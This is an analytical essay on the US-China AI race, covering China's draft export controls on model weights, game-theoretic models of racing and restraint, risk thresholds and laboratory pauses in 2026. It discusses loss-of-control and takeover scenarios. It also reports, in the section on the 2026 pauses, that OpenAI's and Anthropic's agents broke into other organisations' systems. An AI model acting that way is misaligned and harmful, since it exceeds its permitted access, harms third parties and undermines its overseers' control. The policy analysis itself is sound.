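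On 16 October China's commerce ministry published draft export controls. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a company would need a licence to export a model's weights if the model took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked in the world's top ten on any of several measures. No Chinese model is thought to have reached the training threshold, but four have passed the parameter threshold. The draft exempts models that are already public. Ding and Anderson add that it would ban the export of AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets.

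Beijing did not use its draft AI export controls to stop open releases. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the interim registration for publishing models, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the draft as a reminder that the government could stop open releases later. Public consultation on the draft ended on 15 November (Shivam, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, 2026).

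Chinese companies have started to hold back some abilities. Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights only after two weeks of testing with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking skills of their newest models, and that Alibaba did not publish the weights of its latest flagship. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would become strong enough to do real harm.

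China's interest in nonproliferation seems genuine but mixed with other motives. In ChinaTalk's view, the rules for frontier models are mainly meant to protect intellectual property. A limit based on model size would catch a harmless large model and miss a dangerous small one. ChinaTalk's list of AI controls covers cyber capabilities but has no separate category for biology, the area where Hendrycks and colleagues most want an agreement.

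The United States has not done much more about open models. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary review of frontier models for cyber risk apparently leaves out open models, and the administration's AI Action Plan encourages companies to publish them. Both governments want to keep their own models from being used against them, but neither has asked its companies to withhold a popular open model because terrorists might misuse it. The shared interest would look much stronger if China refused an export licence on those grounds or the United States asked an American company to withhold a model.

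### Where the comparison with uranium fails

The comparison between AI chips and enriched uranium is strongest in manufacturing. Only a few companies can make advanced chips, and they depend on machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Because there are so few suppliers, governments can monitor them much as they monitor enrichment plants.

The comparison between AI chips and enriched uranium is weaker in other respects. Inspectors treat 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb. That figure is fairly stable because it depends on physics, whereas the number of chips needed for a given AI ability falls every year. Highly enriched uranium has few civilian uses, so a missing batch is alarming, but companies buy AI chips in the millions for ordinary work, and a few hundred missing chips might be a bookkeeping error. Old chips lose value as better ones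 appear, which makes smuggling less damaging in the long run, but cheaper training partly offsets this.

The comparison between model weights and uranium fails almost completely. Stealing uranium reduces the owner's stock, and the police can take it back, whereas copying a model leaves the original untouched, and recovering one copy is no use if there are others. Weights are more like a bomb's design than its material. States have tried to keep bomb designs secret, but they have relied much more on controlling the material, because a design is useless without it.

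In biology, the equivalent of uranium may be synthetic DNA, laboratory equipment and practical skill. Hendrycks and colleagues compare safeguards on AI models to suppliers' checks on DNA orders, but the DNA checks may be the more durable barrier. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 73 of the 77 people with unfiltered AI and a fully equipped laboratory still failed. Better models may supply more of the missing skill, but a terrorist would still have to get the DNA, and a supplier can refuse an order even if the customer's AI model is open.

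## Does racing raise the risk, and would a rival match restraint?

The United States and China could keep dangerous models from terrorists and still race each other to superintelligence. Supporters of racing and supporters of agreed limits disagree about how much danger the race adds and whether one side would hold back if the other did. The two questions are connected because a state that expects its rival to race anyway has less to gain from caution.

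### The case against racing

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from racers' beliefs that AGI is feasible soon, that the first to control it could dominate everyone else, that national security depends on who is first, and that a rival is racing or soon will. If these beliefs are true, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer neither racing to both racing.

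Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then change the payoffs in three steps. The numbers show only which outcomes a state prefers.

| | Neither races | It races alone | Both race | Only its rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racers' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Doubting that the winner would dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Counting the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

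An AI with the wrong goals might take over, a small group might use an obedient AI to seize power, or a frightened rival might start a war. A series of smaller shocks could also break down society, or people could gradually hand over control. Research on making AI obey would address only the first of these dangers. The others need laws, agreements and new institutions, which take time to set up, and a race would leave less time. Researchers would also have less time to study each generation of AI, half as long if development goes twice as fast. Their work would be less useful too, because there is little point in finding out that a model is dangerous if competition keeps everyone from stopping.

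Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need advanced models to study, and may need AI to do much of the research. This is a good reason not to stop too early, but it does little to justify hurrying, because researchers could learn more from each model if they had longer to study it.

The second step is to doubt that a short lead would bring domination. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the very fast progress that might create a large lead would also make the leader more likely to lose control. They say racing is then no longer the dominant strategy. This is strictly true, but a cautious state would still race given those payoffs. If its rival held back, it would get 3 whether it raced or not. If its rival raced, it would get 1 by racing and 0 by holding back.

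So the argument depends on the third step, which raises the value of mutual restraint to 5. The states are now in a stag hunt, or trust dilemma, where each prefers to hold back if it expects the other to. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is the better choice when:

5p > 3p + (1 − p), so p > 1/3

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see deterrence and cooperation as two ways to raise that chance. They are more confident about cooperation, which could begin with joint safety research and move on to limits backed by inspections and penalties. They are unsure about deterrence, which they expect to work only for a while. States might also train their AIs to seek power over foreign adversaries, which could make the AIs more dangerous to everyone. Deterrence might still buy time for cooperation.

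They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. They think that no rival is certain to race, and that a state would make its rival more likely to race by racing itself. Both points are reasonable, but the racers' worry does not require certainty. Given the numbers in the table, a state should race if it thinks the chance that its rival will race is more than two-thirds.

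### Whether the case for racing defeats itself

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that the beliefs that would justify a race also make it self-defeating. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their survival first.

If China's government understands this, it has a reason to attack an American project before it succeeds. The United States could avoid an attack if China did not see what was at stake, but then there would be no race to win. It could also try to hide the project, but that would be very hard. China might also hold off if it thought it could win, but then the race would be close and leave no time to spare for safety. China could erase the US lead by stealing American models, but preventing theft would give it more reason to attack.

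If the project survives, its owners could still lose control of the AI, which would be especially dangerous because it could defeat every army. The AI would probably also have improved very fast, since a slower project would give rivals time to keep up or interfere, and that would leave little time to learn how to control it. If its owners do keep control, they could also overpower the rest of their own country, so the United States could lose its own democracy by racing to protect democracy from China.

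This is a strong argument against racing for a strategic monopoly. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that it does not apply to people who want a richer country or an ordinary technological lead.

They also describe the situation as a trust dilemma, and think that states could cooperate even if verification were far from perfect. In their example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table seems to swap these last two payoffs.) With the payoffs as given here, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 per cent chance that its rival will.

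In another of their examples, which is much less encouraging, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence it built, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If it regards both outcomes as equally bad, it will build unless it is more than 90 per cent confident of China's restraint. The confidence a state needs can therefore be anywhere from about 11 to 90 per cent, depending on the numbers chosen, and the numbers in these examples are invented. Inspectors might be able to provide the lower level of confidence fairly soon. The higher level looks a long way off, given how little outsiders could see of Anthropic's acceleration in 2026.

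### Cutting corners to win

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the fear of cut corners into a mathematical model. Each team has some ability at building AI and chooses how much care to take. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus care finishes first. Then:

chance of disaster = 1 − the winner's level of care

Suppose ability and care both run from 0 to 1, and two teams are such bitter rivals that each thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. If both know that one team's ability is 0.2 higher, the stronger team can raise its care only to 0.2, because beyond that the other team could win by taking less care. At that level, the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. With a lead of 0.6 it would be 40 per cent, so in this model a bigger lead makes the race safer.

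*Racing to the precipice* also reports that the danger can grow with the number of teams, the enmity between them and, more surprisingly, how much they know about one another's abilities. The table gives the average chance of disaster for two teams, each with an ability equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The milder rivals in the table consider losing to a safe winner half as good as winning.

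| What each team knows | Bitter rivals | Milder rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Neither team's ability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own ability | 67% | 56% |
| Both teams' abilities | 67% | 42% |

The percentages depend on the scale chosen for ability and care, so they are not forecasts. A team that knows it is weak can win only by taking very little care, and stronger teams then have to take less care to stay ahead.

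This is not a strong argument against the inspections and openness that many people recommend, because the extra danger in this example comes from teams learning about their own abilities, which AI laboratories already know fairly well. Learning about the rival's abilities as well doesn't change the average danger between bitter rivals, and it reduces the danger between milder ones. Openness is most dangerous when it reveals that two strong teams are almost level. The model also leaves out the main purpose of inspections, which is to let teams agree to take more care and then check that they have.

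### When a pause is in a state's own interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, build on this model to ask when a state would pause for selfish reasons. Two states each choose to race or pause. Racing makes a state more likely to finish first, but a state that races and finishes first has a 15 per cent chance of losing control. Their choices depend mostly on how bad they think losing control would be compared with how good winning would be.

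The table applies Roussel and colleagues' formulas to a race in which the loser gets nothing and the more capable state usually wins. If two states are evenly matched and only one races, it has an 82 per cent chance of finishing first. In the last column, one state has a 73 per cent chance of winning if both race or both pause.

| Result | Evenly matched states | One state somewhat ahead |
|---|---|---|
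| Both race | Losing control is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good | Less than 2.8 times |
| Each pauses only if it trusts the other to | 1.6 to 8.9 times | 2.8 to 4.3 times |
| Both pause | More than 8.9 times | More than 4.3 times |

If a government thinks extinction would be ten times as bad as victory would be good, it would pause even if its evenly matched rival raced. This conclusion goes further than "Against racing to AGI", which leaves open what to do about a rival that is certain to race.

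But a state that "pauses" in this model can still finish first, and with no risk. That is more like careful development than a moratorium, so the model makes pausing look more attractive than a real halt would be. The paper is a preprint, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. Another author, Dung, also co-wrote "Against racing to AGI" and "Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race", so the three papers are not three independent groups reaching the same view.

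### Three in a million and one in ten

Governments have never agreed on how much risk of extinction is acceptable. The best-known number, Arthur Compton's three in a million, is weakly sourced. It comes from a magazine article that the novelist Pearl Buck based on an interview with Compton and published in 1959, 14 years after the first atomic test. She wrote that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower.

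Compton's 1956 memoir gives no such number. He recalled insisting in 1942 that nobody should build the bomb without a firm conclusion that it could not ignite the air or the sea. Hans Bethe, who worked on the calculations, later said that ignition was impossible, not just unlikely. So the number probably reflects Compton's attitude more than any limit the Manhattan Project applied.

His attitude is clear enough. Katzke and Futerman quote him from Buck's article as saying it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race would reason the other way, as in the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". A 10 per cent risk of losing control would be about 33,000 times Compton's supposed limit. It would also grow if several states took the gamble. Five separate attempts, each with a 10 per cent chance of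 disaster, would have a combined chance of:

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

The physicists could calculate whether the air would burn, but AI researchers have no comparable theory and can only give opinions. Roussel and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,700 researchers in which between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. These estimates could be much too high or much too low, but officials who raced would still be accepting a risk that many experts consider realistic, with no way to show that it was lower.

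### Is a careful leader safer?

Supporters of racing can accept all this and still argue that someone will build superintelligence, so it had better be someone careful. Aschenbrenner made this argument as part of his case for a healthy American lead. The Armstrong model supports him in one respect, since a larger lead in the model lets the winner take more care.

Suppose a careful state has a 5 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and its careless rival has a 20 per cent chance. If the careful state has a 60 per cent chance of finishing first, the overall risk is 11 per cent. If racing raises its chance of winning to 80 per cent and changes nothing else, the overall risk falls to 8 per cent. But if racing also doubles the careful state's own risk to 10 per cent and raises its rival's to 30 per cent, the overall risk rises to 14 per cent.

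The reply therefore works only if the careful state stays careful and does not frighten its rival into cutting corners. Rendall and colleagues doubt that Aschenbrenner's plan would meet these conditions. The plan assumes that China would not attack first, and that the United States could then intimidate China into accepting American safety rules or overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses. It also assumes that the United States would use its lead for safety. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether a superintelligence would have the right goals. This last objection applies to only one administration, but those who want to race and expect superintelligence by 2028 are relying on that administration.

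### What Washington and Beijing say about slowing down

Xi Jinping has spoken more openly than President Trump about losing control of AI. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* reports that Xi warned in June 2026 of a "loss of control" and said in July that countries must work together to keep AI under human control. But his government rejects calls to slow down. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment told CBS News that Beijing sees these calls as an American attempt to assert technological dominance.

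Dario Amodei's proposal in September made that suspicion plausible. He wanted democracies to keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible" so they would have room to slow down. China's foreign ministry responded that "narratives of threat" only disrupted the global governance of AI. This is weak evidence of whether China would match American restraint, because Amodei did not offer China equal terms.

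American officials similarly refused the same month. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that rushing through regulations would make the United States lose the race to China. Senator Ted Cruz said that if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American than Chinese. Trump called the warnings about AI a "sick conspiracy" that pleased only China. Roussel and colleagues had argued in May that fear of losing control was turning into government policy, citing the safety institutes that several countries set up from 2023. These statements in September are evidence against that trend, at least in the United States.

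Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du write in *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026) that Washington fears a slowdown would let China catch up, while Beijing fears it would leave China further behind. An equal slowdown might address both fears, but it would also keep China in second place, so Beijing may want something in return, such as access to chips.

Zhang and Du think the two countries can cooperate on narrow problems without slowing down, for example by containing AI-enabled cyber incidents before they spread through shared software. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, likewise told CBS News that a coordinated slowdown might be the wrong way to approach Chinese companies and officials. She suggested sharing good cybersecurity practice and holding low-level technical talks. Matt Sheehan of Carnegie proposes "AI safety in parallel",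 in which each country reduces the risks in its own interest, whatever the other does. This doesn't require trust, but it would not give either country more time.

### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Most arguments for an American race assume that China is already racing. Rendall and colleagues find this far from clear, since China's public statements and actions do not obviously suggest that it is trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the politics of AI, as concluding that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance was created and promoted almost entirely by people and organisations linked to the United States. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have an interest in exaggerating the threat.

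In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum pointed to other signs that neither country was in a full race. Governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models had open weights. Some of this evidence has since weakened. By October 2026, China had drafted export controls on its largest models, and Alibaba had kept the weights of its newest flagship model private. These steps may have more to do with protecting commercial secrets than with a secret bid for superintelligence.

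On the other side, Roussel and colleagues mention that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion of investment. This shows that a large Chinese company wants to build superintelligence. It doesn't show that the Chinese government has decided to win a race, just as Meta's spending doesn't show what the US government has decided.

The evidence suggests that China is competing hard in AI but has no visible national project to reach superintelligence first. A secret project could exist, and China could start one quickly if it thought the United States was about to pull away. If the United States races because it assumes China is already racing to superintelligence, it may therefore prompt China to start.

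### The laboratories' pauses in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their work, which gives a little evidence about what competitors do when a company holds back. OpenAI described its August pauses in a September post, "Path to Astra", and Anthropic described its own in a post on 31 August. The Press Trust of India reported OpenAI's wider pause in September.

| Company | What it stopped | How long |
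|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Outside cybersecurity tests and its riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments |
| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | Not announced in advance |

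OpenAI said in September that it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. It released its next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, less than eight weeks later.

Competitors kept releasing models. DeepSeek published an experimental one on 21 August, three days after OpenAI announced its first pause. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, but he implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down. There is no public sign that any company stopped training because OpenAI had.

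This is weak evidence that rivals would ignore restraint. OpenAI and Anthropic were mostly repairing their own security after their agents broke into other organisations' systems, and they did not make their pauses conditional on anyone else's. The new models had also been in preparation for months, so we can infer little from their release dates about how competitors responded. The pauses do show that a leading laboratory can stop important work for a few weeks without dropping out of the competition, though a year-long halt would be a much harder test.

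Governments have sometimes matched a rival's one-sided restraint. In June 1963 President Kennedy said that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not, and within two months the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a test ban. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced large cuts in short-range nuclear weapons, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts about a week later. But when Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985, the United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed its tests 18 months later.

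Washington could try something similar with AI. It could, for example, pause construction of the largest datacentres for 90 days, which China could check by satellite, and offer to extend the pause if China did the same. If China kept building, the United States would lose only three months of construction and could start again. If China stopped too, both governments would have a reason to try a limit that was harder to check.
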